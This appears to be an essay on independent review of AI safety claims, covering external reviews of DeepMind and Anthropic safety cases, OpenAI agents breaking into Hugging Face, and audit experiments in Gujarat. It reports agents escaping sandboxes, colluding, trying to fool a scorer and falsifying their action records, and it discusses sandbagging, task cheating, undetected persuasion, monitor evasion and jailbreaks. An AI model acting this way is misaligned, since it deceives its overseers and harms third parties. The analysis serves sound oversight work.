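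Leveson has also suggested that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Other safety specialists disagree. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the US regulator don't show the same bias. A contributor to the same list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, noted that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who study safety cases, reject some of the criticisms but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Both sides rely mostly on professional experience because, as Buhl and colleagues note, there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

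Leveson's own remedy is for reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe. This makes sense because the developer already has people looking for favourable evidence, but it can produce the opposite bias. A determined critic can raise doubts about any safety case, so a long list of objections isn't informative unless the reviewer also explains how much each one matters.

### DeepMind's argument that its model can't scheme

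*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this adversarial approach to a real example. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm in this way even if it had such goals. An inability argument like this one doesn't require the developer to prove what the model's goals are, which is much harder.

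DeepMind's argument has two branches:

- **What harm requires:** to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge.
- **What the model lacks:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

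In logical form:

severe harm → (stealth AND awareness)
NOT stealth OR NOT awareness
therefore, no severe harm

The conclusion of DeepMind's safety case follows from its premises, so a reviewer has to challenge the premises. The first is that a model would need stealth to commit sabotage, which DeepMind supports with an analogy to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The second is that the model lacks this skill, based on its poor performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

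DeepMind's safety case requires the model to lack only one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. This gives DeepMind a margin for error only if its errors about the two are independent. In that case, if it had a 10% chance of being wrong about each, the chance that the model has both would be 1%. But one cause could produce both errors, for example if the model deliberately did badly on all the tests. The reviewers recommended requiring DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. They also doubted that harm requires both, since a model with no situational awareness might find all the information it needs in its instructions.

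Six people did the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, co-created Assurance 2.0, so the team knew the method well but also had an interest in showing that it works.

Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that they wouldn't copy one another's opinions. Between them, they noticed many of the problems that the structured work later developed. A regulator with little time could therefore learn a lot from a few independent readings, if the readers have experience with AI testing and safety engineering.

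### Scope, harm and setting

The reviewers first asked what decision the case was meant to support and couldn't find a clear answer. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the company's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case may have been a research exercise rather than the basis for a release.

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, which treat a missing hazard log or a missing rating of how critical the system is as a serious fault. Those two criticisms are less fair if the case was written as a research paper, which needs neither. Undefined terms and unsupported premises weaken the argument whatever its purpose.

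The most important undefined term was "severe harm". DeepMind had elsewhere described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. DeepMind may have been right not to set the threshold itself, but the reviewers needed one to test the claim, so they defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based this definition on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale.

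The setting was also unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including people who maintain Search and Android. It didn't say whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers wrote their own description of such a system, with eleven components, of which DeepMind had tested only the language model. The other components can supply what the model lacks, for example when stored notes from earlier sessions give it information about its surroundings.

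DeepMind limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months. Over the same period, the company had commercial reasons to improve planning and situational awareness, which make AI agents more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. Their review appeared nearly a year after the case, too late to inform any decision within those four months.

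They then mapped four routes to severe harm:

1. A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a later model takes advantage.
2. Staff rely so heavily on AI that they stop understanding the systems they oversee.
3. A misaligned model causes harm directly.
4. An employee gives a model too much access by mistake.

Staff over-reliance and mistaken access don't require stealth or situational awareness, so both routes would remain possible even if every DeepMind test result were correct. The reviewers gave a badly configured test environment as one example of mistaken access, and the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later in 2026 also began in test environments. The reviewers found these routes by brainstorming, so their plausibility ratings are expert judgments, not measured frequencies.

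DeepMind's main claim was that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, and it didn't mention scheming. If DeepMind meant to cover only scheming, narrowing the wording would fix that problem and leave the other routes for a separate safety case.

### Can accidents refute the argument?

DeepMind's argument that a model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm. DeepMind listed threat modelling and examples as evidence for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with employees.

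They offered two counter-examples in which nobody had to hide anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

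Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and nobody was killed. The loss from the CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold, so the outage refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, if that claim is taken literally.

But DeepMind's reasoning was about sabotage, and an accident doesn't directly show what a saboteur would need. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a misaligned model would have to choose a harmful action, conceal its plan, and get the action past people who might ask questions, perhaps after earlier attempts had made them suspicious. Such accidents are also rare among the enormous number of software updates companies release, so they don't show that any particular harmful change would probably get through.

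If a company's checks miss a harmful change that nobody intended, they could also miss a deliberate one that looks just as ordinary. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore a reason to think that a misaligned model might need less stealth than the most skilled humans are capable of, but it doesn't show that the model would need none.

The reviewers mention a better example, Société Générale, only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank lost €4.9 billion after its trader Jérôme Kerviel took huge unauthorised positions and hid them with fictitious trades. The harm was deliberate and severe, and it happened under a bank's ordinary oversight. DeepMind could reply that Kerviel was good at concealment and knew the bank's controls, so his case supports the need for stealth. The two sides would then disagree about how much stealth is enough, and DeepMind can't settle that without defining "top human-level".

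### How much the test results support

The reviewers asked how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They gave verbal ratings from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" because they considered any numbers too subjective.

The two reviewers who weighed the test results rated them as moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tests, and weak confirmation that it lacks stealth or situational awareness in real use. They said the exercise helped them examine the evidence, but they didn't find its outputs directly useful.

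The best reason for the low rating is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without awareness is twice as likely to fail each distinct test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks awareness by 2^11, or 2,048, while three would multiply them by 8.

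A model can also fail such a test because it uses tools badly or gives up too early, regardless of what it knows about its situation. The stealth tests had a similar weakness. The reviewers considered only two of the five informative, the ones on covering up traces and getting past a monitor.

Even with independent tests and a perfect score, the statistics have limits. Suppose a model goes through 300 independent trials without a single dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

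*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a model passes all 300 trials, a reviewer can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. A model that fails 0.9% of the time would have about a 7% chance of passing all 300 trials, and would fail about 9,000 times in a million uses.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten scenarios with thirty rewordings each, and the model responds the same way to every rewording, the developer has only ten independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to 26%.

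A failure rate estimated from trials applies only to conditions like those tested. Three hundred runs without a failure and with no internet access don't put any limit on how often the model fails with internet access. More trials under the same conditions make the estimate more precise but don't extend it to new conditions.

Test results are harder to interpret when a model may behave differently under test. A model that is safe everywhere would pass all 300 trials, but so would a model that is safe only when it detects a test, provided it always detects them. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1, so the result doesn't favour either, and 300,000 more trials wouldn't change that.

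Inability arguments have the same problem, because a model might deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does, a low score shows only the minimum it can do. DeepMind acknowledged this, but the reviewers found no argument ruling it out. A reviewer can reduce the uncertainty with other evidence, such as records of real use or studies of the model's internal workings.

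Poor test results can still be useful evidence even if sandbagging is possible. To sandbag, a model has to recognise a test and have some reason to fail it, and earlier, weaker models may not have met either condition. If abilities develop gradually, testing each generation could reveal partial ability before a model is good enough to hide it. This argument becomes weaker as models improve.

### Counter-cases and remaining doubt

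Two reviewers each checked one branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised the other reviewer's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), 10 of which DeepMind had already identified. For instance, DeepMind had noted that AI agents can act faster than their overseers, and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither resolved these defeaters nor explained why it could accept the risk.

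The reviewers then combined the most important doubts into counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm. The reviewers wrote three:

- **Evaluations:** DeepMind's tests are too narrow and too dependent on outward behaviour to show that a dangerous ability is absent.
- **Human oversight:** DeepMind doesn't specify the oversight it relies on. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and reviewers get tired or trust the system too much.
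- **Product testing alone:** tests of one model version don't show that the company controls later updates, protects its test software or will resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight.

The objection about human oversight is the most damaging to DeepMind's argument, because the argument's stealth premise assumes that staff will watch a model at least as closely as they watch one another. Barrett and colleagues report that in one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, which also counts against this premise.

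The objection to relying on product tests is reasonable but less specific. It would apply to most published arguments about frontier models, so a regulator learns more from it about the industry than about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of the objection to evaluations also sets a standard that no frontier model could meet through testing. The reviewers note that safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial per second. The figure is therefore more useful as a reason to require monitoring, limits on access and other protections that don't depend on the model passing tests.

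The last step is to judge the remaining doubt. The reviewers did not take this step because they thought the argument had too many unresolved defeaters for a confidence rating to mean much. Confidence is hard to quantify even for a sound case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites earlier findings that some numerical methods can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute probabilities their method produces for high-level claims.

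To help it decide whether to accept a safety case, a regulator can ask the developer which parts are weakest and compare the answer with its own reviewers' list of weak points. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers write their list before they see the developer's, so that the developer doesn't steer their attention.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

With more contact, the DeepMind reviewers could have asked for missing documents instead of reconstructing what they might contain. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had that kind of contact when it reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage. The reports assess the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

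*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached much the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

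| | DeepMind case, April 2026 | Anthropic report, October 2025 | Anthropic report, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| What the reviewers saw | Published documents | Unredacted drafts, internal evidence, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted draft, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
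| Duration | Three months, part-time | About ten weeks | About three weeks |
| Verdict | Important gaps; weak support for the claim about real use | Risk is very low | Risk is very low but not negligible |
| Changes by the developer | None reported | Significant issues fell from six to three | Two significant and six minor issues removed |

The clearest benefit of access came in 2025, when METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for expressing troubling thoughts in its chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to leave those thoughts out, and monitors that read its reasoning would then miss them. Anthropic first reported a negligible amount of training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its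 report. An outsider with only the published report probably couldn't have prompted that correction.

METR also asked to interview staff who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed to interview only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak reassurance, but the method is sound because it doesn't rely on management's account alone.

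METR's main disagreement in 2025 was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down and might recognise tests without showing it. METR still considered the danger small, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

METR raised similar doubts in 2026 about a more capable model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It thought Anthropic hadn't studied closely enough whether the model recognised its alignment tests, which look for harmful goals or behaviour. METR and others had also observed misbehaviour that those tests had missed. On one set of METR's long programming tasks, for example, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

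METR's other major objection was to the evidence that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools. But according to the model's system card, three had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR noted that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. METR could find this problem without special access by carefully comparing two Anthropic documents.

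Anthropic privately told METR that one experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made the result less alarming to METR, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic revised the 2026 report within a week of receiving METR's draft review. Most of the issues that METR then removed concerned missing explanations or unclear reasoning, which a company can fix by rewriting. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's normal training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Its two major objections remained, because answering them would take new experiments. METR (2026) published both reviews, so readers can see what the company first submitted and what it corrected, and recommends reading the review of the earlier draft.

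METR also sorted its objections by severity, which the DeepMind reviewers did not do for their defeaters. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, while a "critical" one is likely to change the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical issues in 2026, so readers can tell that its many criticisms did not amount to a rejection.

The reviewers with more access had less independence. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check both reviews before publication, and in 2026 the company could also veto publication. METR reports that it reworded one minor point to protect confidential information, without affecting its major conclusions. It wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions. The DeepMind reviewers had much less information, but they don't report that DeepMind had a veto.

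METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 also depended on evidence that a reviewer wouldn't have before release. The model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise.

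## How much does independent review improve safety claims?

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its reports on sabotage, but correcting a report doesn't necessarily make the model safer. For review to reduce harm, reviewers have to find errors, developers or regulators have to act on them, and those actions have to work. Most of the evidence about AI covers only whether reviewers find errors. The best evidence on all three steps comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

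### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They left 240 factories in the old system and moved 233, picked at random, to a new one with four changes:

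- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The old audit system worked badly. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to one of the study's funders, puts the average price of an audit under that system at about 24,000 rupees. A thorough audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The new system paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit.

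In the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The figures for airborne particles were worse. Auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. If every factory in the 7% really was over the limit, then 93 of every 100 factories got a clean report, and 52 of those 93, or 56%, were breaking the law. Without an audit, a regulator would have put the chance at 59%, so a clean report lowered that estimate by only three percentage points.

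The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, which the research summary describes as a 28% reduction. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Those penalties were a credible threat because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the factories for some period in the year before the trial.

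This experiment answers all three questions. Re-checks exposed false reports, factories responded to more honest reporting, and emissions fell. The experiment didn't measure illness or deaths, but the link between emissions and health is well established.

The trial is a limited guide to AI for two reasons. First, the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool and the re-checks, though they have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped. Second, the regulator had a number to measure, a legal limit to compare it with and a record of punishing violators. Honest reviews of AI models may achieve less where there is no agreed limit or where developers don't expect a penalty. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors, but Gujarat found them convincing enough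 to adopt the reforms in January 2015.

### Why twice as many inspections achieved less

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same regulator, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at a random half of their sample and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

In preliminary results from the funder's 2013 report, inspections rose from about two to four a year, and the regulator cited the factories for more violations. But pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero.

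In 2013 the researchers attributed this to the several steps the regulator had to take after an inspection before it could punish anyone. By 2018 they put more weight on poor targeting. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on the suspected worst offenders. Half of the factories got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

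The two explanations are compatible. If only extreme violators face severe penalties, most random visits will reach factories with little to fear.

The audit reform assigned auditors to factories at random, so factories could no longer pick a lenient one. Random selection wasted visits in the inspection experiment because it sent inspectors to factories that the regulator had no reason to suspect. An AI regulator that can run only a few full evaluations a year should probably focus them on the models and claims it doubts most. Random checks would still help keep reviewers honest. Targeting also depends on good information, and the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution even though it used its discretion well.

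### Nimrod and the 737 MAX

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who depended on the factories for their income, the outside reviewer of the Nimrod safety case was independent of the company that wrote it, but its review still failed. BAE Systems wrote the safety case for Britain's Ministry of Defence, whose project team brought in a separate company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that BAE Systems had presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

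QinetiQ had a separate employer and a separate client, but it didn't form its own judgment from the evidence. The project team that accepted the safety case wasn't independent either, because it was also responsible for keeping the Nimrod in service within a budget. Britain set up a separate military aviation regulator in 2010, after Haddon-Cave recommended one.

The review of the Boeing 737 MAX had a different weakness. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing controlled the pay and careers of the people who acted on the FAA's behalf on the 737 MAX. The FAA didn't fully understand MCAS, flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

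The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's delegated employees had known about safety concerns and hadn't passed them on to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure. These reviewers had the expertise and could see the evidence, but they worked for the company they were checking. The committee also found cases in which the FAA's own engineers, who didn't work for Boeing, raised problems and were overruled by FAA managers after Boeing objected.

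Investigators studied these two reviews because aircraft crashed, so the cases can't show how often reviews of this kind fail. They do show that a regulator needs to know who employs the reviewer, what evidence the reviewer examined and who can overrule the reviewer, as well as whether the reviewer is a separate organisation.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

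| | OpenAI's account | METR and Redwood's account |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From May 2026, with OpenAI's later response | Almost entirely 7–13 July |
| Main subject | How the agents got out, how OpenAI responded, what it plans to fix | What the agents did, why, and how they cooperated |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own records and staff | Records that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine of its researchers |
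| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, except that OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The outside reviewers established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible. That comparison may confuse agents with models, since OpenAI names two models and could run many copies of each.

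Their finding about motive matters more for safety claims. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking on Hugging Face for material that would help them solve their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer can hide answers better if agents are only after those, but if they are trying to fool the scorer, it also has to doubt its other test results, including those it uses to argue that a model is safe.

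The investigators found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

However, OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its oversight. By late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents in a cyber test, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. In early July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI made fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days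 after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and Axios reported them under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Wijk and colleagues couldn't have reported most of this because it was outside the agreed scope of their review. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI brought in other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

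The two reports aren't fully independent of each other. OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work for its own analysis, and the outsiders used OpenAI's records. If those records were wrong or incomplete, both reports could contain the same error.

The investigators tested how complete their evidence was. OpenAI first gave them about 285 agent records that its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later it supplied 1,196 records that matched a simple search for any use of the main message board. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose records they had accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other reviewers could use this method whenever a developer chooses the evidence, if they can get a second set of records to compare it with.

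OpenAI has published a plan to tighten its security, monitoring and incident response. The plan is evidence that the company responded to a serious failure, but the outside investigation didn't assess whether the plan would work.

### What UK AISI's tests added

UK AISI's tests show that skilled outsiders can add a lot in a short time. Its testers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, whereas the public contest produced only two narrow jailbreaks for a stand-in model. The comparison isn't exact because the models and conditions differed, but anyone who relied on the contest alone would have overestimated how hard the safeguards were to get around.

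UK AISI reported a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which gave outsiders similar information about an OpenAI model. In both cases, the tests replaced a general statement about strong safeguards with an estimate of how long an expert needs to defeat them.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show how much harder the fixes made misuse.

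None of these AI cases has a control group. OpenAI might have found the same weaknesses without UK AISI, and companies that invite reviewers may already be more careful than others. Each new model also differs from the last in many ways, so something other than the review could explain a change in safety. The most serious harms are so rare that even a very effective review programme might not visibly reduce them for years.

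Researchers can more easily test whether reviewers find errors, because a developer can plant a flaw in a model and see who discovers it. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025, training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the team without that access didn't. Four teams and one model are a very small sample, but the result suggests that access greatly affects whether reviewers find flaws.

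### Access, information and time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time for testing. They propose three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send requests and read the output, sometimes including the written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
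| AL2 | "Grey-box": also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | "White-box": full access to internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

More access to a model helps testers with specific problems. Reading its written reasoning can help them tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. Seeing the probabilities it assigns to words makes measurements less noisy, so testers can learn more from the same number of trials. Training it further can reveal abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out.

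Reviewers also need to know what the developer has already tried. Otherwise, they may repeat the developer's tests and miss the same problems. More access can also help the developer, because reviewers can re-run a test with a suspicious result and avoid wrongly reporting a dangerous ability.

Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues point out that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The Hugging Face investigation benefited from extra time. OpenAI originally planned for two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. The investigators say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led to significant revisions. A report written after the first two days would have relied on the smaller set of records that OpenAI's staff had picked.

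That investigation doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels. The investigators had over a thousand unredacted records and could question staff, but they couldn't run the main model involved. They could therefore describe what its agents had done but not test how the agents would act in a different situation. Because a single access level can hide important gaps like this, reviewers should list what they could and couldn't see.

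Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. They equate AL1, which gives evaluators the least access and information, with "best practice", AL2 with "the state of the art" and AL3 with "more innovative" methods. Under this mapping, a company that provides only AL1 could say it follows best practice. However, the mapping is only the researchers' interpretation, and the AI Office could set a higher standard.

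Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar-looking scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires auditors to get more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

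The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. So even the recommended audits could not rule out that a company had deceived its auditors about something important. That is a good reason for an audit report to state its level, since readers might otherwise assume that the auditor had ruled out such deception.

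### Choosing and paying the reviewer

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, which removes the most obvious incentive for a favourable report. But OpenAI decided who got access, and it supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. An unpaid reviewer who hopes to get access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. They disclosed all of this and published many unflattering findings, so there's little sign that OpenAI got a lenient report.

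Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also say it is urgent to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

One such method comes from Gujarat. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could use the money to hire reviewers, whom it would assign to models. Purely random assignment might not work, because an expert on biological weapons can't necessarily judge a claim about cyberattacks. The regulator could choose at random among the reviewers qualified to assess each risk. With only two or three candidates, this wouldn't add much variety, but the developer would still not choose its own reviewer.

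Paying reviewers for accuracy is harder to copy from Gujarat, where engineers could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second reviewer of an AI system can repeat a test on the same model version, but often no one knows the true level of risk. Paying reviewers for each flaw they report would encourage false alarms, and paying them for agreeing with a second team would encourage both teams to use the same conventional tests. A regulator could avoid this problem by planting flaws, because it would know the right answer in advance. It could then measure whether reviewers catch known kinds of flaw, though perhaps not whether they catch new ones.

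### Cost, leaks, scarce expertise and false reassurance

Review takes money and staff time, and it can delay a release. A developer has to set up access, answer questions and supervise visitors. The $400,000 of model use at OpenAI covered six days of work by three people. That sum is small for a company with billions in revenue, but it could be a serious burden for a small one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a named contact person and standard procedures would reduce the work. Matching the depth of review to the size of the change would reduce it more, provided that someone other than the developer can check that size.

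Leaks are a more serious concern. Reviewers with access to internal data might work out a model's size and design, and someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. A dishonest reviewer could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and list protections that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. Software can also let reviewers run certain tests on a model without holding its weights. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for large models.

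These protections can also restrict what reviewers tell the public. A confidentiality agreement that protects trade secrets may also let a company block criticism, as in METR's 2026 agreement with Anthropic. The Hugging Face agreement was better in this respect. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They reported that it had removed nothing important, apart from redactions they described in the text.

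A shortage of experts is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. Gujarat's auditors appear to have had the necessary skills already, so better incentives were enough. Few people have the skills to review AI systems, and a law that suddenly required many more reviews could lead to weak ones. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and teams drawn from several organisations.

AI could do some of the work, but the Hugging Face investigation also shows the risks of relying on it. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, but they say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without it. Using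 a model from another company would at least have removed the most obvious conflict of interest.

A weak review can also be worse than none if people trust a model more because of it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could turn into a box-ticking exercise. They want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, and they propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. The paper's proposals are sensible, but they would test auditors less rigorously than the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat did. A stated assurance level wouldn't have exposed QinetiQ's failure to read BAE Systems' reports, but a second reviewer who opened them would have seen the unresolved hazards.

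## When does a competitor's evidence help a regulator?

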